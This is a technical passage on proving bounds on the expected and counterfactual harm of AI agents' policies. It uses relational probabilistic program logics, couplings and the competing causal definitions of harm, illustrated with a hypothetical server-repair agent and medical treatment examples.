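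The most disputed of these conditions is *independence*, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one never changes which of the two is better. CVaR violates it. Suppose that one server in a thousand develops a fault, and the agent can fix the fault in one of two ways:

| | Expected harm after the fault | CVaR after the fault | CVaR before anyone knows about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
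| 3 units of harm for certain | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 units with probability 0.02 | 2 | 100 | 0.2 |

An agent that minimises CVaR would plan to use the risky fix but reject it once a fault occurred. An agent that minimises expected harm would choose the risky fix both before and after the fault. The wp rules rely on this consistency when they replace the rest of a program with a single number for each state.

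The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the condition. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, she argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes because they are the worst. No choice of utility function can reproduce this weighting. In her theory, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. If we apply this to harm with cautious weights, we get a weighted mixture of CVaRs for different fractions. We can therefore prove an upper bound on the mixture using one threshold per fraction.

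Other critics think expected value gives catastrophes too *much* weight. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion units of harm counts the same as one unit for certain, so remote possibilities can dominate every decision. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that views of this kind have even stranger consequences, such as judgements that depend on minute differences in probability. A cut-off is also awkward to apply to a program, because one disaster may correspond to millions of final states, each with a probability below the cut-off.

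A safety specification can avoid part of this dispute. Someone choosing the best policy needs a single ranking, but a specification can set several bounds at once, such as limits on expected harm, CVaR and the probability of losing a database. The reversal in the table is mainly a problem for an agent that keeps re-planning to minimise CVaR. It matters less for a limit that somebody checks once before deployment.

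All of these measures depend on the probability of disaster, 0.00002, which is hard to estimate by testing. If the true probability were ten times higher, the expected harm would be 0.2 and the CVaR 20, but a thousand test runs would most likely show no disaster at either probability.

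## Comparing the expected harm of two policies

Operators often have to compare a new version of an agent with the old one. Suppose a new version of the repair agent works faster, but its chance of harm per attempt is 0.012 instead of 0.010. Both versions succeed in half of their attempts. Dividing the harm rate by the success rate, as before, gives an expected harm of 0.024 for the new version and 0.020 for the old one, so switching adds 0.004 to the expected harm.

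For a loop this simple, two separate wp proofs are enough, one giving an upper bound of 0.024 for the new version and the other a *lower* bound of 0.020 for the old one. But any slack in either bound loosens the bound on the difference by the same amount.

When the environment is poorly known, the looseness of separate bounds can be much larger than the difference between the two versions. Suppose the old version's harm rate varies between 0.01 and 0.03 from attempt to attempt in an unmodelled way, and the new version's rate is always 0.002 higher. The best separate bounds are then an upper bound of 0.064 for the new version and a lower bound of 0.02 for the old one, which show only that the increase is at most 0.044. The actual increase is 0.004. A *relational* proof, which covers both versions at once, can establish this without an estimate of either version's total harm.

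### Pairing the outcomes

A *coupling* of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs of outcomes in which the first outcome follows the first distribution and the second outcome follows the second. A coupling may otherwise pair outcomes in any way.

In a single attempt, the old version does harm with probability 0.010 and the new version with probability 0.012. One way to pair their outcomes is to give both versions the same random integer `u` from 0 to 999. The old version does harm if `u` is below 10, and the new one does harm if `u` is below 12. Another is to let each version draw its own number.

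| Outcome of one attempt | Shared draw | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both do harm | 0.010 | 0.00012 |
| Only the new version does harm | 0.002 | 0.01188 |
| Only the old version does harm | 0 | 0.00988 |
| Neither does harm | 0.988 | 0.97812 |
| Average gap in harm | 0.002 | 0.02176 |

Both columns are couplings, since in each the old version does harm in 1% of pairs and the new one in 1.2%. The two versions never actually run side by side on the same random numbers. The coupling is a proof device, and it need not describe what would have happened to a particular server under the other version.

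The *Kantorovich distance* uses the best coupling available. For a relational expectation $\mathcal{E}$, such as the gap in harm between two outcomes, the distance between distributions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ is

$$\mathcal{E}^{\#}(\mu_1, \mu_2) = \inf_{\mu} \, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\mathcal{E}],$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all couplings of the two. The idea comes from the problem of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest cost, with $\mathcal{E}$ as the cost of moving a unit of probability from one outcome to another. For the single attempt the distance is 0.002. No coupling can do better, because the new version does harm in 0.2% more cases and those cases have to be paired with something harmless.

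The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals the Kantorovich distance for the relational expectation that is 1 when two outcomes differ and 0 when they are the same. For the single attempt it is also 0.002, but it can differ from a distance that accounts for amounts of harm. If two policies behave identically except that one destroys ten million units of value with probability one in a million, their total variation distance is 0.000001, while their expected harms differ by 10. When the harm function has a maximum $M$, expected harms can differ by at most $M$ times the total variation distance. When the harm function is unbounded, the total variation distance does not limit how much expected harms can differ.

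### The expected-difference theorem

Couplings matter for safety specifications because of a short theorem that Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues (2021), in *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity*, prove. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the distributions over final states of two programs that stop with probability 1, and let $h$ be a harm function with a finite average under both. Then for every coupling $\mu$ of the two,

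$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_1}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_2}[h]\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(s_1, s_2) \sim \mu}\big[\,|h(s_1) - h(s_2)|\,\big].$$

The difference in expected harm is at most the average gap in harm between paired runs. This holds for every coupling, including the one with the smallest average gap, so the Kantorovich distance is also a bound.

The proof starts with the first member of each pair, which follows $\mu_1$. The average of $h(s_1)$ over the pairs is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_1}[h]$. Likewise, the average of $h(s_2)$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_2}[h]$. Averages are linear, so the difference between these two expectations is the average of $h(s_1) - h(s_2)$ over the pairs. The absolute value of this average is at most the average of $|h(s_1) - h(s_2)|$, in which positive and negative gaps can't cancel.

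Cancellation is therefore the only source of slack in the bound. With the shared draw, nothing cancels because the old version never does harm when the new one doesn't, so the bound for a single attempt is exact. With independent draws, the true difference is 0.01188 − 0.00988 = 0.002, but the theorem adds the two numbers instead of subtracting them.

An operator who only cares whether the switch makes things worse can replace the absolute gap with $\max(h(s_1) - h(s_2), 0)$, where $s_1$ is the outcome of the new version. The same argument then bounds the increase in expected harm, and pairs in which the new version does better count as zero.

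### Rules for two runs at once

The calculus of Aguirre and colleagues carries a relational expectation backwards through two runs of the same program from different starting states. To compare two policies, we write them as one program with a parameter. For the repair agent, the parameter is `limit`, which is 10 in the first run (the old version) and 12 in the second (the new one).

```
while done = 0:
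    u := uniform draw from 0, 1, ..., 999
    harm := harm + [u < limit]
    done := 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
```

Subscripts say which run a variable belongs to, so $\text{harm}_1$ is the old version's harm. The rules are close relatives of those for wp:

| Program | Relational pre-expectation for $\mathcal{E}$ |
|---|---|
| `skip` | $\mathcal{E}$ |
| `x := e` | $\mathcal{E}$ with $e_1$ in place of $x_1$ and $e_2$ in place of $x_2$ |
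| random draw of `x` | the smallest average of $\mathcal{E}$ over all couplings of the two draws |
| `C; D` | the pre-expectation for `C` of the pre-expectation for `D` of $\mathcal{E}$ |
| `if G: C; otherwise: D` | the result for `C` if $G$ holds in both runs, the result for `D` if it holds in neither, infinity if it holds in only one |
| `while G: C` | the least fixed point of the equation that unrolls the loop once, again with infinity if $G$ holds in only one run |

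The infinities are there because two different branches may stop with different probabilities, in which case their outcomes have no coupling. To avoid them, the program above adds $[u < \text{limit}]$ to `harm` directly. The earlier version used an `if` there, and only the new agent would take the harmful branch when `u` is 10 or 11.

Any coupling for a random draw gives a valid upper bound, so there is no need to find the best one. For a uniform draw, it is enough to match the values one to one. The invariant rule for loops follows from Park induction, as it does for wp, but the invariant $I$ is now a relational expectation.

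For the two repair agents we can try

$$I = |\text{harm}_1 - \text{harm}_2| + c \cdot [\text{both pending}],$$

with the value infinity if only one repair is pending. Working backwards through the loop body:

1. Both runs share the coin flip for `done`, so they stop together or not at all, and the reserve $c$ becomes $c/2$.
2. The assignment adds $[u_1 < 10]$ to one side of the gap and $[u_2 < 12]$ to the other.
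3. Both runs share the draw of `u`, so these two terms differ with probability 0.002, and the gap grows by at most that much on average.

The condition is $0.002 + c/2 \le c$, so $c = 0.004$ is enough. If both agents start with no harm done, their expected harms differ by at most 0.004, and this bound equals the exact difference. The theorem implies that no coupling can have a smaller average gap, so 0.004 is also the Kantorovich distance.

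With independent draws of `u` and a shared coin, the gap changes with probability 0.02176 per pass and the reserve is 0.0435, almost eleven times the true difference. Most of the excess comes from the coupling, whose exact average gap is about 0.0426. The invariant is slightly higher because it counts every mismatch as widening the gap, though a few narrow it.

The shared-draw proof uses only the fact that the two limits differ by 2, not the number 10. It therefore works unchanged if the limit is any function of the number of attempts, as long as both versions use the same function. This settles the case with the drifting harm rate. The same reasoning covers other shared harm. If every attempt also runs a third-party script that does an unknown amount of damage, we let both runs share the script's random choices, and the damage cancels.

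It cancels only if the script behaves the same way in both runs. Suppose each unit of harm already done makes the server more fragile and raises the harm rate of later attempts by 0.05. After a mismatch, the two runs have different harm rates, so the gap in harm between them tends to widen. The invariant then needs an extra term proportional to the gap, and the bound rises from 0.004 to about 0.0042. If the feedback were strong enough, no finite bound of this form would exist.

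### Loops that fall out of step

Now suppose the new version also succeeds less often, with probability 0.4 per attempt. Its expected harm is 0.012/0.4 = 0.03, so the switch adds 0.01. We can let both versions share a number `v` between 0 and 9, so that the old version succeeds if `v` is below 5 and the new one if it is below 4. But when `v` is 4, the old version stops and the new one continues. The loop rule assigns infinity to this case, which has probability 1/10, so the result is infinite. Another coupling would not help, because the different success rates make some mismatch unavoidable.

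Aguirre and colleagues add a rule for such loops. While both runs are in the loop, it works as before. Once only one of them is, the rule holds the other run's state fixed and applies ordinary wp reasoning to the one that continues. The invariant is again the gap in harm plus a reserve, which now depends on who is still working:

| Repairs pending | Reserve |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.01 |
| Only the new version's | 0.03 |
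| Only the old version's | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0 |

For the first row, one pass adds 0.002 to the gap on average, leaves only the new version running with probability 0.1, and leaves both running with probability 0.5. That comes to 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the check succeeds and the bound is exact.

The rule applies only if both loops stop with probability 1. In addition, the probability that either loop is still running after $i$ passes, multiplied by the largest possible gap at that point, must tend to zero as $i$ grows. For the repair agents, this product is at most $(0.5^i + 0.6^i) \cdot i$, which tends to zero.

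The second row of the table is the new version's total expected harm. So the proof needs an absolute bound, but only for the cases in which the runs separate. With the drifting rate from before, the new version's harm rate could be as high as 0.032, and its reserve when running alone rises to 0.08. The reserve for both is then 0.02. Separate bounds would give 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.

In an example from the same paper, two loops make $N_1$ and $N_2$ passes, and each pass adds 1 to a counter with probability $p$. The rule bounds the difference between the expected counts by $p \cdot |N_1 - N_2|$. If an agent takes 120 risky steps where its predecessor took 100, with the same risk $p$ at every step, the change adds at most $20p$ to the expected number of accidents.

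### The price of going one statement at a time

The wp rules are exact, but the relational rules only give upper bounds. Aguirre and colleagues explain why with two programs that set `x` and `y` by flipping fair coins. The first flips for `x` and then `y`, and the second flips for `y` and then `x`. In both programs, the values of `x` and `y` are independent fair coin flips, so the final distributions are identical and the distance between them is 0.

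At the last flip, the first program has already fixed `x` and is flipping for `y`, while the second has already fixed `y` and is flipping for `x`. The final states match only if each coin lands on the value the other program has already fixed for that variable. Each coin does so with probability 1/2, and the best coupling makes them succeed or fail together, so the states differ with probability 1/2 whatever happened at the first flip. Choosing the best coupling separately for each pair of statements therefore gives a distance of 1/2, although the true distance is 0.

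A coupling gives 0 only if it pairs the first flip of one program with the second flip of the other. A backward calculation can't do this, because it handles both programs' last statements first and then the statements before them. Keeping the sequence rule therefore makes the calculus inexact, but a soundness theorem guarantees that its results are never below the true distance.

A coupling also cannot show how loose its bound is. A small average gap proves that two policies are close, but a large one may only be the result of a bad coupling. To prove that two distributions are far apart, Aguirre and colleagues return to separate wp calculations. They pick a function with values between 0 and 1 and calculate its exact expected value for each run. The difference between these two values is a lower bound on total variation, which upper bounds on the values would not provide.

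They try this on a program that takes a string of $N$ bits and at each step flips one bit at random or, with probability $1/(N+1)$, does nothing. After $K$ steps, the average fraction of ones differs by exactly $\left(\frac{N-1}{N+1}\right)^K$ between starting from all zeros and starting from all ones. This difference is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two output distributions, and the best upper bound from their coupling is $N$ times as large. For 10 bits and 20 steps, the distance is therefore between about 0.018 and 0.18.

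### Two proofs about learning algorithms

The calculus has handled programs whose absolute performance nobody can predict. One example is *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard method for training neural networks. It starts from some parameters $w$, repeatedly picks a random training example, and moves $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the *loss* on that example. The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the model does. The expected loss at the end depends on the data, so a program logic can establish little about it.

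One can still ask how much it depends on any single example. Take two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in exactly one, and let both runs pick the same position in their lists at every step. With probability $1 - 1/n$ they see the same example, and under the assumptions below the step does not push their parameters further apart. With probability $1/n$ they see the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$, where $\alpha_t$ is the size of step $t$ and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. The invariant is the current distance plus the average growth still to come:

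$$\|w_1 - w_2\| + \frac{2L}{n} \sum_{j=t}^{T-1} \alpha_j.$$

After $T$ steps from the same starting point, the expected losses on any example, seen or unseen, differ by at most $\frac{2L^2}{n} \sum_{t} \alpha_t$. With $L = 1$, 100,000 training examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.002. A learning algorithm with this kind of stability performs about as well on new examples as on its training set. Moritz Hardt, Ben Recht and Yoram Singer had proved this bound by hand in 2016.

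The proof assumes that the loss is convex, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, and that no step is larger than $2/\beta$. Neural network losses are not convex, so the bound does not directly apply to them.

The second proof concerns *TD(0)*, an algorithm from reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward an agent will collect from each state if it follows a fixed policy. (If the rewards are amounts of harm, it estimates future harm.) In every round it goes through the states. For each it samples an action, a reward $r$ and a next state $j$, and replaces the old estimate $V[i]$ with

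$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot V[i] + \alpha \cdot (r + \gamma \cdot V[j]),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor, both below 1.

The initial estimates are usually guesses, so Aguirre and colleagues ask how long these guesses affect later estimates. They compare two runs that start from different estimates but share every action, reward and next state. The rewards cancel in the gap between the two runs' estimates, so the new gap at state $i$ is at most $1 - \alpha$ times the old gap there plus $\alpha\gamma$ times the old gap at the next state $j$. Each round therefore multiplies the largest gap over all states by at most $k = 1 - \alpha + \alpha\gamma$, and $N$ rounds multiply it by at most $k^N$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $k$ is 0.99, and an initial gap of 100 falls to at most about 0.66 after 500 rounds.

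The proof requires no information about the rewards or how the environment behaves, except that the environment is the same for both runs. It therefore doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate, since two runs can produce similar estimates that are both far from the true value.

### Without matching the random draws

The calculus above compares two runs of the same program and works best when both make the same random draws in the same order. The older relational logics have this restriction too. *Probabilistic relational Hoare logic* (pRHL), which dates from 2009 and is widely used in cryptographic proofs, relates two programs through conditions that are true or false of a pair of states. Its rule for random draws requires a one-to-one matching between the values the two programs can draw.

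That fails for very simple pairs of programs. *Complete Relational Logic for Infinite-Dimensional Quantum Programs with Unbounded Assertions* (Barthe, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we can read as two kinds of accident. In the first program, a single draw sets `a` to 1 with probability 1/4. In the second, two safeguards fail independently, each with probability 1/2, and `b` is 1 if both fail. `a` and `b` have the same distribution, but the first program makes one draw and the second makes two.

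The logic *eRHL*, which Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic*, introduce, can prove such facts. Its statements have the form

$$\{\varphi\} \;\; C \sim D \;\; \{\psi\},$$

where $C$ and $D$ may be entirely different programs and $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are relational expectations. The statement is valid if, for every pair of starting states, some coupling of the outcomes gives $\psi$ an average of at most $\varphi$. If both repair agents start with no harm done, we can take 0.004 for $\varphi$ and the gap in harm for $\psi$, and the expected-difference theorem does the rest.

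Numerical post-expectations make it possible to show that `a` and `b` have the same distribution without matching the draws. For $z$ equal to 0 or 1, the post-expectation is $[a = z] + [b \ne z]$ and the pre-expectation is 1. The average of this sum is the probability that `a` equals $z$ plus the probability that `b` does not. If the average is at most 1, then `a` is no more likely than `b` to equal $z$. If this holds for both values of $z$, the two distributions are equal, because the probabilities in each add up to 1.

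The average of a sum is the same under every coupling, so each program can be analyzed separately. For $z = 1$, working backwards through the first program turns $[a = 1]$ into 1/4, and doing the same for the second turns $[b \ne 1]$ into 3/4. For $z = 0$, the results are 3/4 for the first and 1/4 for the second. eRHL has *one-sided* rules for calculations like this, which step through one program while leaving the other unchanged, and *two-sided* rules, which step through both together.

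eRHL treats endless runs differently from the calculus of Aguirre and colleagues. A coupling in eRHL may pair an outcome with a special symbol for "never stops", and such pairs add nothing to the average. This lets the rules relate programs that stop with different probabilities, but it opens the same loophole as counting harm only in final states. If the new repair agent is replaced by one that hangs immediately, the logic can prove that its average gap in harm to the old one is 0, however much harm the old one does. A bound on the difference in expected harm therefore needs a separate proof that both programs stop with probability 1.

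Avanzini and colleagues also allow a program to call unknown code. If two programs call the same unknown procedure with the same inputs, and the procedure cannot touch the variables in the invariant, then the invariant still holds after the call. If the procedure can call back into the programs, those callbacks must also preserve the invariant. This is a formal version of the argument about the third-party script.

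Other logics in the family differ in what they measure and in the programs they cover. EpRHL, from 2018, adds a numerical distance to the true-or-false conditions of pRHL and bounds the distance after a run by a linear function of the distance before it. It was the first of these logics to yield the stability bound for gradient descent, but the proof needed a complicated rule for sequences of statements, which Aguirre and colleagues do without. *Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (Haselwarter, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents *Approxis*, which covers a much richer language, in which programs can pass functions around and store them in memory. Each proof has a budget of *error credits*. Treating a draw from $N + 1$ values and a draw from $N + 2$ values as if they had the same result uses up $1/(N+2)$ in credits, the probability of the one value that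 only the larger draw can produce. The credits limit how often two programs behave differently, which is a total variation bound, but they don't measure how much harm the difference does. Foxtrot extends this kind of relational reasoning to programs whose parts run at the same time.

### What completeness promises

A logic is *complete* for a class of statements if every valid statement in the class has a proof. Relational logics had no general completeness result for about fifteen years after pRHL, because validity requires only that a suitable coupling exists, and the rules might be unable to construct it.

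Avanzini and colleagues prove completeness when the programs stop with probability 1 and the post-expectation is *split*, meaning that it is the sum of a function of the first state and a function of the second. Many other statements have an equivalent in split form, as equality of distributions did above, so the result also covers total variation distance, differential privacy, everything valid in pRHL, and the Kantorovich distance for any bounded metric.

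Barthe, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality*, extend this to all bounded post-expectations. They use a classical theorem, *Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality*, which expresses a minimum over couplings as a maximum over split functions:

$$\inf_{\mu} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\psi] \;=\; \sup_{f,\, g} \big( \mathbb{E}_{\mu_1}[f] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_2}[g] \big),$$

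where $f$ and $g$ range over bounded functions with $f(s_1) + g(s_2) \le \psi(s_1, s_2)$ for every pair of states. For the repair agents, let $\psi$ be the gap in harm, $g$ the new version's harm capped at some large number, and $f$ minus the old version's harm with the same cap. Capping never widens a gap, so this choice is allowed. As the cap rises, the right-hand side approaches 0.024 − 0.020 = 0.004, which is the average gap under the shared draw.

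The gap in harm is unbounded, so the 2025 result does not quite cover it. The 2026 paper by Barthe and colleagues does cover it, for a logic closely related to eRHL, by proving completeness for every post-expectation that is bounded from below. The proof uses only three rules: one weakens a statement, one applies wp to each program separately, and one reduces an arbitrary post-expectation to all the split functions below it.

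The proof that these three rules suffice does not construct a coupling. It considers each of the infinitely many permitted pairs $f$ and $g$, and for each pair it uses the exact expected values of both programs. The general method for proving a relational bound therefore requires the kind of separate calculation that two-sided reasoning about the shared draw avoided for the repair agents. Completeness does not depend on the two-sided rules. It guarantees that a proof of the best bound exists, but even for two policies with a lot in common, it does not guarantee a proof that avoids calculating each policy's expected harm.

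## Harm compared with what would have happened

A relational proof may pair the outcomes of two programs in any way, because the pairing has no effect on the difference between their averages. The pairing does affect other quantities. Suppose, for example, that an old treatment and a new one each injure half of the patients who take them. Switching to the new one does not change the expected number of injuries, but it may injure patients whom the old one would have spared. The number of such patients depends on whether the two treatments injure the same people.

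| Share of patients | Same half injured | Opposite halves injured |
|---|---|---|
| Both treatments would injure them | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only the old one would | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the new one would | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither would | 1/2 | 0 |
| Difference of averages | 0 | 0 |

*Counterfactual harm* compares what happens to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a *default action*, here the old treatment. It counts only the cases in which the person ends up worse off. If $h_a$ is the harm under the action and $h_d$ the harm under the default, it is

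$$\mathbb{E}[\max(h_a - h_d,\, 0)].$$

This average depends on the coupling of $h_a$ and $h_d$. Each column of the table is a coupling, and which one is correct depends on the patients. Swapping $h_a$ and $h_d$ gives the counterfactual benefit, and the difference of averages is the harm minus the benefit. This is 0 − 0 in the first column and 1/2 − 1/2 in the second, so it is 0 in both.

### What the injury rates leave open

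Let the action injure a patient with probability $p$ and the default with probability $q$, and let $x$ be the share of patients whom both would injure. The action alone then injures a share of $p - x$. The overlap $x$ cannot be larger than $p$ or $q$. It also cannot be smaller than 0 or $p + q - 1$, because the share that at least one of them injures, $p + q - x$, is at most 1. Putting in the largest and the smallest possible $x$ gives

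$$\max(0,\, p - q) \;\le\; \text{share injured only by the action} \;\le\; \min(p,\, 1 - q).$$

Both ends of the range are possible. Suppose every patient has a random number between 0 and 1, and the action injures those below $p$. The two injured groups overlap as much as possible if the default injures those below $q$, and as little as possible if it injures those above $1 - q$. With $p = q = 1/2$, the probability of harm relative to the default can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. For a single attempt by the new repair agent, with the old one as the default, it can be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.012.

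A trial can measure $p$ and $q$, but it cannot observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited data cannot determine the share, except when one of the two outcomes is certain for people with the same recorded features. Recorded features do narrow the range. Suppose half the patients carry a gene, and each treatment injures 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else. Each still injures half of all patients, but applying the formula within each group lowers the upper limit from 50% to 10%.

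Causal assumptions can narrow the range further. If the action never prevents an injury that the default would have caused, the share is exactly $p - q$. Tian and Pearl show in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000) how such assumptions reduce a range to a single number. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial causal knowledge to rule out some couplings and searches the rest by linear programming.

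### Two definitions, one disagreement

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm as a loss of a person's utility compared with the default action. The formula for counterfactual harm above is a version of this definition.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

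- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

"Caused" is a technical term here, and it applies if the alternative would have led to the better outcome while certain other facts stayed as they actually were.

The two definitions give different results for an example that Richens and colleagues introduced. Half of the patients with some disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a death rate of 20%. The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) works out the comparison, assuming that a patient's responses to the disease and to each treatment are independent:

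| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues (default: no treatment) | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues (default: being cured) | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues hold that Treatment 1 harms nobody, because the patients who die after it would have died anyway. In their view, Treatment 2 harms only the half of the patients it kills who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues count everyone Treatment 2 kills as harmed, because it killed them before the disease could. They also compare each treatment with every available alternative, and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of the patients who die after Treatment 1.

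Suppose an agent deletes a database a moment before an intruder would have done so. Under the simple formula, the agent does no harm, because the owner would have lost the database anyway. Richens and colleagues have a second version of their definition for such cases, which holds the intruder's actual behaviour fixed. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing what to hold fixed lets the modeller tailor the result.

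In reply, Richens and colleagues describe an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. A sniper then shoots the soldier, but a different sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed that the other sniper did not fire, so it counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, although no attempt could have saved him.

The definition with a default action is much easier to use in a program logic because it needs two copies of the program and one post-expectation. The rival definition needs a copy for every alternative action and a search over which facts to hold fixed.

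### Why one good coupling is not enough

The relational logics prove that *some* coupling gives the gap in harm an average of at most $d$. This bounds the difference in average harm, which is the same under every coupling. It does not bound counterfactual harm from above, because the coupling in the proof may not describe the real patients or servers. The proof shows only that counterfactual harm could be $d$ or less. For example, if two treatments injure opposite halves of the patients, switching treatments harms half of them, but a relational proof can pair the patients injured by one treatment with those injured by the other and give a gap of 0.

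One remedy is a *structural causal model*, in which fixed functions calculate every outcome from the action and some random background factors. Running the model twice with the same background factors, once for each action, shows what would have happened to the same patient. Both runs fit into one ordinary probabilistic program, so the wp rules apply. Here is a single attempt by each version of the repair agent on the same server, if the two versions have trouble with different servers:

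```
server := uniform draw from 0, 1, ..., 999
harm_old := [server < 10]
harm_new := [10 ≤ server < 22]
```

The post-expectation is $\max(\text{harm\_new} - \text{harm\_old},\, 0)$. Working backwards through the two assignments turns it into $[10 \le \text{server} < 22]$, and averaging over the random draw gives 0.012. If the last line were `harm_new := [server < 12]`, the result would be 0.002. The new version does harm with probability 0.012 in both cases, so no test of that version alone could show which line is right.

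The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues describe give probabilities for what happens after each action, which determine $p$ and $q$ but not the overlap. A model for counterfactual harm must also specify which random events the two runs share, including after one run has stopped and the other is still going.

The other remedy is a bound that holds under every coupling. Since harm is never negative, $\max(h_a - h_d, 0)$ is at most $h_a$. *Any upper bound on an action's expected harm is therefore an upper bound on its counterfactual harm, whatever the default.* For complete runs of the new repair agent, this bound is 0.024, compared with an increase in expected harm of 0.004. For injuries, the same reasoning gives the limit $p$. The limit $1 - q$ follows because the action can only add harm for patients whom the default would spare. Ordinary wp proofs about each program separately are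 enough for both limits, although $1 - q$ requires a lower bound on $q$.

These bounds are useful when harm is rare. They are much less useful in medicine, where many patients would do badly under any treatment.

### The do-nothing specification

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised thesis for the programme (May 2026), lists the kinds of specification the programme is meant to make expressible, including a limit on how likely harm may be "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

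This could mean that acting raises the probability of harm by at most some amount, or that acting rarely harms anyone who would otherwise have been fine. The two treatments show how much depends on the choice. Suppose the limit is 5%:

| Reading | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | −30 points: passes | −30 points: passes |
| Counterfactual harm, with the causal model | 0%: passes | 10%: fails |
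| Counterfactual harm, bounded over all couplings | up to 20%: not proved | up to 20%: not proved |

Ammann classes the specification among "counterfactual queries", which fits the second reading better. The second reading is also the one to use if the guarantee is meant to protect individuals, because a difference of averages lets an agent offset injuring one person by saving another. But relational proofs alone would then not be enough, and the programme would need causal models or bounds over all couplings. The first reading is sufficient for limiting, say, the total number of blackouts, and is far easier to prove.

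There is also a case against the second reading. Suppose a treatment saves 15 patients in a hundred and kills 10 who would have lived. A rule that requires at least twice as much benefit as harm would rule it out, and five more patients in every hundred would die than if the treatment were used. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that when the outcome is death, policies chosen by counterfactual harm generally lead to more deaths than policies chosen by average outcomes.

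Harm can sometimes be avoided with little loss of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, Richens and colleagues find that a lower dose can cut counterfactual harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, and trials cannot fully test those assumptions.

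A guardrail that learns would still face this difficulty with more data. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm open, so it could mean being worse off than under the default. Two theories can then agree on every observable probability and differ only in the coupling between outcomes under the action and under the default. Observations can't distinguish them, so a cautious guardrail that treats both as plausible has to keep using the more pessimistic one.

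### Whose default?

With "do nothing" as the default, doing nothing is harmless by definition. Beckers and colleagues find this unacceptable in the medical example, because a doctor who minimised harm would leave every patient untreated rather than give Treatment 2, even though that treatment cuts deaths from 50% to 20%. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should depend on the question. Doing nothing is a natural default for a passer-by with no duty of care, but when a doctor's guidelines require Treatment 1, the natural default is to give it, and withholding it can then count as harm.

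People can also disagree about the right default in a single case. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and injures its own driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with not intervening, which would have injured Bob more severely. Bob compares it with being alerted in time to steer around the obstacle himself. Both comparisons are defensible, and a proof can use either. Choosing between them is a moral judgment about what Bob was owed. Ammann's programme includes work on how the people affected by a specification should have a say in acceptable levels of risk, and they need a say in the default too.

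"Do nothing" is ambiguous for an agent that takes many steps. If the repair agent has already taken a server offline to work on it, doing nothing *from now on* leaves the server offline, but if the agent had *never started*, the server would still be running with its faults. Abandoning the job halfway does no harm when measured against the first default.

Using the previous version of an agent as the default avoids this problem but creates another, because the default moves with every release. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

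| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover fully |

They rank extensive resistance as worse than resistance to weak antibiotics, and both as worse than latent tuberculosis. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics make at least half of the patients better off and at most half worse off. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics make at least two thirds of patients worse off.

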